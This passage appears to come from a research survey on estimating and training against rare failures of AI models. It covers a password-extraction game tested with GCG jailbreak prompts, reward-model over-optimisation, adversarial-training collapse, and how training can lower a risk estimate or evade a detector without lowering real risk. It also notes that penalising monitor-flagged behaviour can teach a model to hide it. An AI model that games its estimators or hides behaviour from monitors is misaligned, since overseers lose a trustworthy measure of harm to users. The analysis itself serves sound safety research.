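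On real messages to the eleven models, the true worst probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These figures are for 44 test prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. For some other scores, such as reply length, the forecast was usually too high, apparently because the scores level off near an upper limit.

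### Training a model that is easier to evaluate

A better curve cannot reveal a phrasing that the test set lacks. The alternative is to change the model until the forecast works. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried this for average performance. Their objective credits a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for its reward and charges it for being hard to evaluate:

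maximise: average reward − β × (true value − estimated value)², averaged over starting states.

The value of a starting state is the policy's expected total reward from there, and β sets how much accuracy matters. The policy runs once from each of a few fixed starting states, and an evaluator uses the rewards to estimate the value of others.

If the evaluator stays fixed, greater accuracy can mean lower reward. Suppose policy A earns 10 with a squared error of 4, and policy B earns 9 with a squared error of 1. The objective is higher for A when β is below 1/3 and for B when β is above it. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, in general, raising β never increases the error or the reward.

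To soften the trade-off, they train the policy together with the evaluator, a small transformer that learns from the results of recent policies. The policy's gradient includes how the policy affects the assessment, so training favours test behaviour that gives accurate information about behaviour elsewhere. They report lower evaluation error with competitive rewards across six simulated games and control tasks.

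### The forecastability loss

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the idea to the tail. Training a model to minimise the forecast directly would be dangerous because of how the line extrapolates. In the two-point example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 messages is 3 × (highest test score) − 2 × (tenth-highest test score), so training could lower it by making the tenth-riskiest message riskier.

They penalise the forecast's error instead. Each training step splits a pool of inputs into a small fit set and a much larger deployment set, both scored by the current model. The line fitted to the ten highest fit scores predicts the highest, second-highest and further scores in the deployment set, and the forecastability loss is

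Σ *w*ⱼ × (forecast of the *j*th-highest score − actual *j*th-highest score)².

The sum covers only the ranks beyond the fit set's range, and the weights *w*ⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Training also needs a term that keeps the model useful, which for language models is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

Both the forecast and the actual score depend on the model's weights, and the gradient passes through both. Take the unusual phrasing again, with a forecast score of −2.05 and an actual score of 0.37:

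| Score | Slope of the squared error | Effect of gradient descent | With the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fit score | −14.5 | Raises it | Blocked |
| Tenth-highest fit score | +9.7 | Lowers it | Allowed |
| Highest deployment score | +4.8 | Lowers it | Allowed |

When the line underpredicts the worst deployment score, the gradient pushes hardest to make the riskiest message used in the fit even riskier, because that raises the forecast towards the true value. When the line overpredicts, as its built-in bias makes likely, every sign reverses and the gradient raises the worst deployment score. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the plain loss often made models predictable by making many of their scores worse.

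They therefore apply a mask that deletes every part of the gradient that would raise an input's score. All inputs share the same weights, so an update can still raise some scores indirectly. But the only direct way left to correct an underprediction is to reduce risk.

The other failure was memorisation. When each input always stayed on the same side of the split, the optimiser raised the scores of the inputs in the fit set and left those of the deployment inputs unchanged. The loss on held-out inputs was orders of magnitude higher than on the training inputs. Drawing a new random split at every step prevents this, since an input that helps fit the line at one step may be in the deployment set at the next.

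They measured both problems on a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. The error in the table is the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt, in orders of magnitude, and the leak probabilities are typical values for the worst prompt:

| Training | Mask | Forecast error, before and after | Worst leak probability, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed split | Off | 2.9 → 0.33 | 11% → 55% |
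| Fixed split | On | 2.9 → 6.36 | 10% → 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| New split at every step | On | 3.08 → 0.070 | 7% → 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Without the mask, the forecast became about nine times more accurate, but the worst prompt became five times more likely to extract the password. With the mask and a fixed split, the model became much safer but harder to forecast. Only the last recipe improved both safety and forecast accuracy. It also trained for 200 steps instead of 50 and rescored its inputs more often, so the new splits may not explain the whole difference from the row above.

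### The password game

In the main experiment, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. The model failed if the first word of its reply was the password. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of this failure, however small. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on 7 others. Each password had 935 test prompts, including 3 jailbreaks built with GCG. A random fit set of 44 prompts therefore usually contained none of the jailbreaks, while the other 891 prompts almost always contained at least one.

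They compared forecastability training with two alternatives. Calibration leaves the model alone and corrects its forecasts with a fitted scale and shift. Supervised fine-tuning directly lowers the leak probability on the same pool of prompts, with the same KL penalty. The results on the held-out passwords were:

- **Safety:** Forecastability training and supervised fine-tuning both cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.
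- **Forecasts:** Forecastability training reduced the squared error about 60-fold on average, and about 75-fold with calibration added. The median run improved 46-fold. A typical miss shrank from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2.
- **Side effects:** The forecastability-trained models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, and the original model answered 15. The models from supervised fine-tuning managed between 0 and 9.

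The revised paper corrects two of the original comparisons. The first version mistakenly used a different rule for placing the scores on the line when it computed forecasts for supervised fine-tuning, so its figures for that baseline (about 16-fold, and 6-fold with calibration) were wrong. It also reported that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's ordinary behaviour more than a hundred times as much, as measured by KL divergence. That figure was measured at a token that opens the model's hidden reasoning; at the first word of the reply, the ratio was 1.8.

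The revision also tests larger models. In the first version, an eight-billion-weight model's forecasts improved only 1.4-fold, which seemed to suggest that the method works less well at scale. The revision attributes this result to training the model too briefly and to the model leaking the password so often that failures were no longer rare. Longer or faster training on the same prompts gave 6-fold to 34-fold improvements.

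The researchers then wrote stricter instructions, so that leaks were rare again. Across four model sizes, they found average improvements of 131-fold to 1,499-fold, with wide variation between runs. On the four-billion-weight model, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2 after forecastability training and about 6 after supervised fine-tuning. On the eight-billion-weight model, the factors were about 10 and 600, although supervised fine-tuning did better in one of the three runs.

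Forecast accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety here. Before training, the worst prompt made the four-billion-parameter model leak the password almost every time, so always forecasting a certain leak gave a squared error of only 0.009. The trained model was much safer but had a squared error of 0.113.

A model could also pass the test but leak the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of the four-billion-weight model. The original leaked the password in 4.8% of them, and neither trained version leaked it in any. That is reassuring, but it only supports a leak rate below about 4 in 10,000 on those prompts, not the 10⁻⁴⁰ suggested by the calculated probability of the first word.

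The gains held under other forecasting formulas. With the strict instructions, the smallest model's pooled improvement was 171-fold under the formula used in training and 153-fold to 267-fold under five others. The improvement was still 59-fold when the fit and deployment sets came from different distributions, with only the mildest kind of prompt in the fit set and only the other kinds in the deployment set. But the training sets were split the same way, so this doesn't test a shift that training didn't anticipate.

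### Real messages, and a gentler version

Schwarzer and Niekum built the rare jailbreaks into the password game by hand. The revision adds experiments on real user messages marked as toxic, where a failure is a reply that begins with an offensive word. All 12 runs, on four model sizes, improved the forecast, but the training ruined the models. On each of 256 ordinary prompts, every trained model's most likely first token was a pair of asterisks, and the models whose replies the researchers read gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. The KL penalty had acted on the token that opens the hidden reasoning, so it did not protect the reply. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

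Even in healthy models, much of the gain can come from compression. If training pushes all the high scores down until they are nearly equal, almost any line predicts the worst one well. The revised paper offers a "minimal-change" version to limit this. It lets a score that training has lowered rise again, as long as it does not exceed its original value, and it penalises any large change in the spread of the high scores. A corrected measure removes the benefit of compression, and values below 1 mean that the forecast got worse:

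| Prompts | Training | Improvement in forecast | Improvement without compression | Fall in worst failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords | Mask only | 185-fold | 0.20 | 45 orders of magnitude |
| Passwords | Minimal change | 4.4-fold | 3.45 | 2.6 orders of magnitude |
| Real messages | Mask only | 6.4-fold | 0.18 | 46 orders of magnitude |
| Real messages | Minimal change | 3.2-fold | 3.18 | 1.7 orders of magnitude |

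By this measure, the mask-only gains came entirely from compression. Schwarzer and Niekum consider those gains valid because the forecast is more accurate, and they recommend the mask when lowering the risk matters at least as much as forecasting it. For most other purposes they recommend the minimal-change version, whose models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally after training on the real messages. The improvement on those messages, about threefold, is the better evidence that the method works outside constructed examples.

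### The gridworld

The other experiment trained a policy to cross an 8 × 8 grid to a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 1 in 650 was full of them. The risk score was the policy's regret, meaning how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible route's. The fit set had 96 layouts and the deployment set had 1,920, so there was about an 82% chance that trapped layouts would appear in the deployment set but not in the fit set.

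The grid is small enough to compute the regret exactly. In place of supervised fine-tuning, the comparison method directly lowered the average regret on the same layouts. Relative to the original policy, the results on new layouts were:

| Method | Ordinary reward | Worst regret | Improvement in forecast | Improvement with calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration only | Unchanged | Unchanged | – | 6-fold |
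| Lowering average regret | 1.18 times | 2.6 times lower | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Forecastability training | 1.27 times | 3.5 times lower | 14-fold | 52-fold |

Forecastability training gave the safer policy, but its forecasts were better only after calibration. Before calibration, simply making the policy better at its task improved the forecasts just as much.

Exact regret can rarely be computed outside such toy environments. The revised paper therefore includes a version of the experiment that estimates rewards from sampled runs and uses the score-function identity for the gradient. With 16 runs per layout, forecasts improved about 30-fold, compared with 10-fold under ordinary reward maximisation. With a single run per layout, they still improved 6.5-fold, but the average reward fell from 0.76 to 0.16. Most of the ten layouts with the riskiest noisy scores were not actually among the riskiest.

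### Extreme-value fits that lower the tail itself

Other reinforcement learning work uses a fitted tail to make a policy safer rather than more predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum describe two examples from 2025. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, by Davar, Godin and Garrido, estimates the CVaR of a policy's total cost from a fitted tail and lowers it by gradient descent. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gao, Zhou and colleagues, limits an extreme quantile of the cost, a level that only a tiny share of runs exceeds.

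Fitting the tail lets CVaR training use tail fractions too small to sample. The usual method, peaks over threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold. The distribution has scale and shape parameters, and the shape determines how slowly the tail thins out. A formula then gives the CVaR at any smaller tail fraction.

Suppose 5% of runs have a cost above 10, and those runs exceed 10 by 2 on average. If the fitted tail's shape parameter is 0, which gives an exponential tail, the average cost over the worst 1 in 100,000 runs is about 29. If the shape parameter is 0.2, that average is about 57, even though the average excess is the same. A developer who trains against the fitted value therefore relies on a parameter that is hard to estimate from a small sample.

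These methods fit the tail of one policy's own costs, whereas the forecastability loss concerns the worst case across tasks the policy has not encountered. Both depend on what the sample contains. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit can follow thicker tails than a straight line can, but gives no more information about a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample.

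## How a model can lower the estimate without lowering the risk

An estimator that leaves out a kind of failure gives too low a number for any model that can fail that way. The problem gets worse when a developer trains against the number, because training rewards whatever lowers it. Write the estimate as

log *p̂* = log *p* + *e*,

where *e* is the estimator's error on the current weights. Training can lower the left side by making failures rarer or by making the error more negative, and gradient descent does both. When most of the fall comes from the error, the estimate no longer tracks the risk, which is a Goodhart effect.

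### Picking the lowest of many estimates

The simplest case is the cruder method Hilton mentioned, which estimates *p̂* for several models and keeps those with low estimates. Suppose training saves 100 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages), each with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that the estimator's errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so it is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average about −2.5, so the checkpoint with the lowest estimate has an estimate of about 10⁻⁸·⁵. A developer who releases it would expect about three failures in a billion uses, when the true probability implies about a thousand.

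If the checkpoints really do differ, picking the lowest estimate helps somewhat. The table gives typical results for 100 checkpoints:

| Typical spread of the true *p* | Typical estimator error | Apparent improvement | Real improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Factor of 10 | 320-fold | None |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 1.6 | 22-fold | 15-fold |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | 640-fold | 4-fold |
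| Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | 150,000-fold | 2-fold |

The worse the estimator, the larger the apparent improvement and the smaller the real one.

Running the same estimator again would reveal the error only if the error changed from run to run. Parulekar and Liu found that estimates from repeated runs of their splitting method on the same token varied little compared with the differences between tokens. A checkpoint with a misleadingly low estimate would therefore probably get another low estimate on the second run.

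Gradient descent can exploit an estimator's errors more efficiently than picking checkpoints does. Suppose the gradient of the error *e* is as long as the gradient of log *p* and unrelated to it. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a small gradient step that lowers log *p̂* gets about half of its improvement from log *p* and half from the error. If the error's gradient is three times as long, only about a tenth of the improvement comes from log *p*. An estimator could be accurate to within a few percent on the original model and still misdirect most of the training if its errors change quickly with the weights.

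### An assumption that training can break

Some errors come from an assumption built into the estimator, and training can exploit the same assumption at every step. Suppose a failure happens only when two activations in the network both exceed 4. Each follows a standard normal distribution, so each exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. An estimator that treats them as independent multiplies the two probabilities and gets 10⁻⁹. The true probability depends on how closely the activations move together:

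| Correlation | True *p* | Estimate *p̂* | Underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | None |
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 490-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 11,000-fold |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 32,000-fold |

The estimate doesn't depend on the correlation, so a penalty on *p̂* doesn't discourage the correlation, and the ordinary task loss determines how strong it becomes. If a shared signal helps the assistant with everyday questions, training may well link the two activations.

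The estimate can even fall while the risk rises. Suppose training lowers the mean of both activations by half a standard deviation, so that each exceeds 4 with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate falls 87-fold, to 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. If training also makes the activations perfectly correlated, the true failure probability rises about 3,400-fold, from 10⁻⁹ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Real estimators make similar assumptions. Quadratic Logit Decomposition makes them about activations, and layer-by-layer methods make them about their errors. In Parulekar and Liu's tests on fixed models, Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly overestimated, which is the safer direction. But those tests are weak evidence about models trained to lower the estimate, because that training favours weights for which the estimate is too low.

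### Failures that the proposal or the detector misses

Importance sampling avoids assuming that activations are independent, but its estimate counts only the failures that the proposal draws. Of the three phrasings that trigger the bleach reply, A accounts for 90% of *p* = 10⁻⁷, B for 9% and C for 1%. Suppose the proposal learns from recent failures and ends up drawing almost only A. Training then removes the failure on A, the next thousand draws contain no failures, and the estimate drops to its floor. The true probability has fallen only tenfold, to 10⁻⁸. If the repair also made the assistant fail on a new phrasing that one message in a million uses, the true probability has risen about tenfold, while the estimate stays at its floor.

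The estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal gives every failure some probability, but this helps little in practice because almost every batch can still give too low an estimate. If the proposal draws phrasing B once in a million draws, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain no B. The rest typically contain one, with a weight of 0.009, which adds 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimate, a thousand times B's true contribution. These rare overestimates make the average over all batches correct. Reichherzer and colleagues measured an 80-fold underestimate on a fixed model for a similar reason.

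The failure test *C* can have gaps too. Suppose *C* flags a reply that tells the user to mix bleach with an acid only if the reply contains the word "bleach". Training against *C* might produce replies that call the bleach "the white bottle under the sink" instead. The estimate would fall, and so would *p* as *C* defines it, but just as many users would breathe chlorine gas. A detector that catches only a small fraction of each kind of failure can still guide training, but *C* misses this kind entirely.

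A controller can also exploit mistakes in its simulator's physics. More generally, penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour can teach the model to hide that behaviour from the monitor.

### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

Nobody appears to have trained a network to lower a rare-event estimator's *p̂* and compared the fall in *p̂* with the fall in the true *p*. The closest experiment is the password experiment in which Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a mask, and the forecast became more accurate while the worst leak probability rose fivefold. But their training minimized the forecast's error, not the forecast itself. The best-documented cases come from neighbouring fields, where failures are common enough to count.

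One of them began as an attempt to make adversarial training faster. PGD takes several gradient steps for every image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one, moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss. The loss at that point is in effect an estimate of the worst loss any allowed change could cause, and training lowers that estimate. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. It correctly classified 85.18% of clean images and 0.00% of images under a strong PGD attack.

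Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed such a network through training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy on test images changed abruptly:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, the attack used in training | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a developer who checked the one-step estimate then would have found it accurate to within 5%. Soon afterwards the estimate was useless, and anyone watching only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had suddenly become twice as robust.

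FGSM finds the exact worst change if the loss is linear across the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss was to linear by comparing its gradient at an image with its gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients usually agreed early in training but stopped agreeing at the collapse. Training had made the loss so curved that the single step no longer led towards the failures. The same thing happened even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters.

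Wong and colleagues noticed that in collapsed networks, the changes PGD found that caused failures tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the allowed region. FGSM tests only the edge, so they suspected that its examples lacked variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to the corners of the region. The resulting network was about as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%), so taking several steps seems to matter more than variety.

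In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, starting FGSM from a random point raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. But when they lengthened the step to twice the limit on pixel changes, the network collapsed again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start works mainly by making the average change smaller, which keeps the one-step estimate accurate. The random start prevented the collapse for pixel changes of up to 9/255 of the full range but failed at 10/255.

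Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the loss gradient pointing in roughly the same direction throughout the region. Of the fast methods they compared, only GradAlign avoided the collapse at larger sizes. It leaves the estimator unchanged and keeps the network in a state where the estimator works. A developer might do the same for a tail estimate, for example by penalising the correlation between two activations that the estimator treats as independent. This is speculative, and the developer would need to know which assumption training is likely to break.

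Later researchers described the collapse similarly. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes it to the network learning to make its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) says the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images, and reports that the collapse also happens with a second single-step attack. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), the many proposed fixes still don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to show how well other methods avoid the collapse.

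### Robust overfitting

A stronger attack doesn't remove the problem entirely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD for much longer than necessary. The loss on attacked training images kept falling. On attacked test images, the error rate reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and then rose:

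| Dataset | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In the FGSM case, a better attack on the same images would have revealed the problem. Here the attack is the same in training and testing, and the gap arises because the images differ. The network learns to resist attacks on its training images but becomes less resistant to attacks on others. Group DRO failed in a similar way when networks fitted every training example. If a developer estimates *p̂* on a fixed set of a thousand red-team prompts, training could lower *p̂* to 10⁻¹² on those prompts and hardly change it on new ones.

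Rice and colleagues found that the overfitting cast doubt on several years of reported progress. TRADES, then a leading method, had an error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. But plain PGD training reached 43.2% when stopped at its best point. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

### Over-optimising a reward model

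RLHF offers the clearest curves of an estimate improving while the quantity it stands for gets worse. The estimate is the reward model's score, which training raises. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the true score measurable by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against one of them, and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

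They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. Two formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

- picking the best of several replies: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α reflects how well the small model's score predicts the gold score at the start, and β reflects how quickly that relationship breaks down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives a gold score that peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to its starting value when *d* = 10. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, and larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined.

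In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors.

Nobody has fitted such curves to a tail estimate. The decline could come earlier or later there, but it would be much harder to see because the true *p* is too small to measure by sampling.

### Upper bounds and best guesses

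A sound upper bound *B* is at least as large as *p* for every setting of the weights, so if training lowers *B* to 10⁻⁹, *p* is at most 10⁻⁹. A best guess might be accurate on average for a certain kind of network, but training can move the weights to a setting where the guess is too low.

The probability that the two activations both exceed 4 can't be higher than the probability that the first one does, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. That number is therefore an upper bound at every correlation. Training can lower the bound only by making at least one of the activations exceed 4 less often, which also lowers the maximum possible failure rate.

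However, the bound is usually far too high. With independent activations, it is 32,000 times the true probability. In the Alignment Research Center's example with 20 features, multiplying the probabilities gave 10⁻⁴⁰, but the same kind of bound gives 10⁻². To lower the bound to 10⁻⁹, training would have to make one of the 20 features almost never appear in ordinary use, even though the model might already be safe. Training image classifiers with interval bounds similarly reduces their accuracy.

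Exact calculation avoids this looseness but quickly becomes infeasible. Wong and colleagues verified a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier got 97.53% of the digits right under PGD, and the exact figure was 96.8%. The exact calculation took too long when they allowed changes of 0.3, or when the network was trained on anything more complex than handwritten digits.

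The Center works on best guesses because it considers proven bounds infeasible in general. Interval bounds, for example, become very wide after a few layers. The Center acknowledges that it is hard to know whether best guesses are reasonable, especially after training against them. But even a proven bound holds only for the stated input distribution and failure test, so it wouldn't have helped with the white bottle under the sink.

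Statistical confidence bounds are not sound in this sense, because selecting among models weakens them. Suppose all 100 checkpoints have *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the developer tests each one on a million inputs. A given checkpoint has a 0.7% chance of showing no failures, which would suggest that *p* is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of the 100 will. Using a bound of 7.6/*n* instead of 3/*n* corrects for this, but requires about two and a half times as many tests. No simple correction exists for gradient descent, which in effect chooses among an enormous number of models, so the developer needs fresh test inputs once training is over.

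### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Searching for failures again after each update, as the simulator studies do, is necessary but not enough. FGSM training generated new adversarial examples for every batch, but the model's robustness to stronger attacks still collapsed because the training used the same weak attack method each time.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with a small check. At the end of each pass through the data, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, without training the network on the attack, and they stopped training when accuracy under it suddenly dropped. The network kept 38.86% accuracy under the full attack, when it would otherwise have ended with no robustness, but its accuracy on clean images was 71.14% instead of 85.18%. The check worked because a five-step attack doesn't depend on the assumption that had failed.

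A check with different weaknesses is harder to find for rare failures. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition both assume independence by default, so a model that learned to exploit that assumption could get a low estimate from both. Importance sampling over inputs doesn't need the assumption, but it often returned zero on the rarest tokens in their benchmark, and a second zero would only seem to confirm that the model is safe.

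A check also loses its value once the developer uses it to choose models. In the checkpoint example, a second estimator with independent errors would typically put the chosen model's failure probability at about 10⁻⁶, which is correct. If the developer instead picked the checkpoint with the lowest average of the two estimates (on the logarithmic scale), that average would be about 10⁻⁷·⁸, roughly 60 times too low. The developer would then have no unused estimator to reveal the error.

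**Early stopping.** Rice and colleagues found that no other single remedy, including stronger regularisation and most kinds of data augmentation, clearly beat early stopping, except that training on additional unlabelled images sometimes did better but gave very unstable results. Stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy measurement of the error rate on new inputs. A thousand test images are plenty when the error rate is 43%, but at *p* = 10⁻⁷ the developer would need either billions of tests or another estimator.

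**Anchoring to the original model.** Many methods penalise the KL divergence from the original model, partly to limit how far training can exploit the estimate. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password-game experiments, the minimal-change version had a divergence of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ from the original model, one-twelfth that of the mask-only version, but it lost most of the risk reduction.

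A small KL divergence does little to limit rare failures. Depending on the direction in which it is measured, a divergence of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ would allow a failure probability to rise from 10⁻⁹ to between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. An anchor limits how much training damages ordinary behaviour, which has most of the probability. A direct limit on each risk score, like the one in the minimal-change version, is more useful for rare failures, but it works only for inputs that the developer can score.

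### Keeping the estimate reliable during training

One of Matolcsi's worries about the Alignment Research Center's plan is that training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk. He writes that the estimate must be reliable enough that training against it "doesn't lead to dangerous Goodharting". A constant error is harmless, but changes in *p̂* have to match changes in *p* on every model that training passes through. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can achieve this because he thinks estimating low probabilities well is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

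The Center's main hope is its plan to update the estimator alongside training. The estimator would track the correlations that training selected between layers and treat the rest as random. The Center hopes this will be accurate enough because the network's behaviour shouldn't depend on the exact values of correlations that training never selected. In the two-activation example, the estimator would record the updates that linked the activations, and *p̂* would rise towards 3 × 10⁻⁵ as the link formed.

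Training against the estimate complicates this argument. If the estimator treats a correlation as random, the penalty can change it without raising *p̂*, so it may stop being random. The plan can still work if the estimator also records what each penalty step does to the weights. That seems possible in principle, since the developer has every gradient, but the Center has no working method yet, even for ordinary training. One of its researchers thinks it fairly unlikely that every part of the plan will work as hoped, though the Center has alternatives, such as learning some of the structure from experiments.

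### Counting failures in small models

A brute-force count relies on none of an estimator's assumptions. The test proposed earlier, training one of Wu and Hilton's small transformers to lower *p̂* and then counting its failures, could therefore reveal a Goodhart effect if the starting probability is high enough. In a count over about 4.3 billion inputs, the number they used, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear about 43,000 times. If training cut its probability a thousandfold, it would still appear about 43 times, enough to measure *p* to within about 15%. A token that started at 10⁻⁸ would probably not appear at all after the same reduction.

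The researcher would then compare how much *p̂* and *p* fell. If *p̂* fell a thousandfold and *p* fell 800-fold, the estimator would have stayed reliable during training in that model. If *p* fell only fivefold, the test could show when the gap opened, and whether a second estimator or a limit on activation correlations would have caught it. Counting failures every few hundred steps would also show whether the gap grows gradually, as with reward models, or appears suddenly, as with FGSM.

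Good results in a small transformer would be only weak evidence about a large one. The failures Wu and Hilton study are single tokens, which they note would be easy to filter out in practice, and their inputs are strings of independent tokens. A model writing long replies to real messages can fail in many more ways that an estimator could miss.
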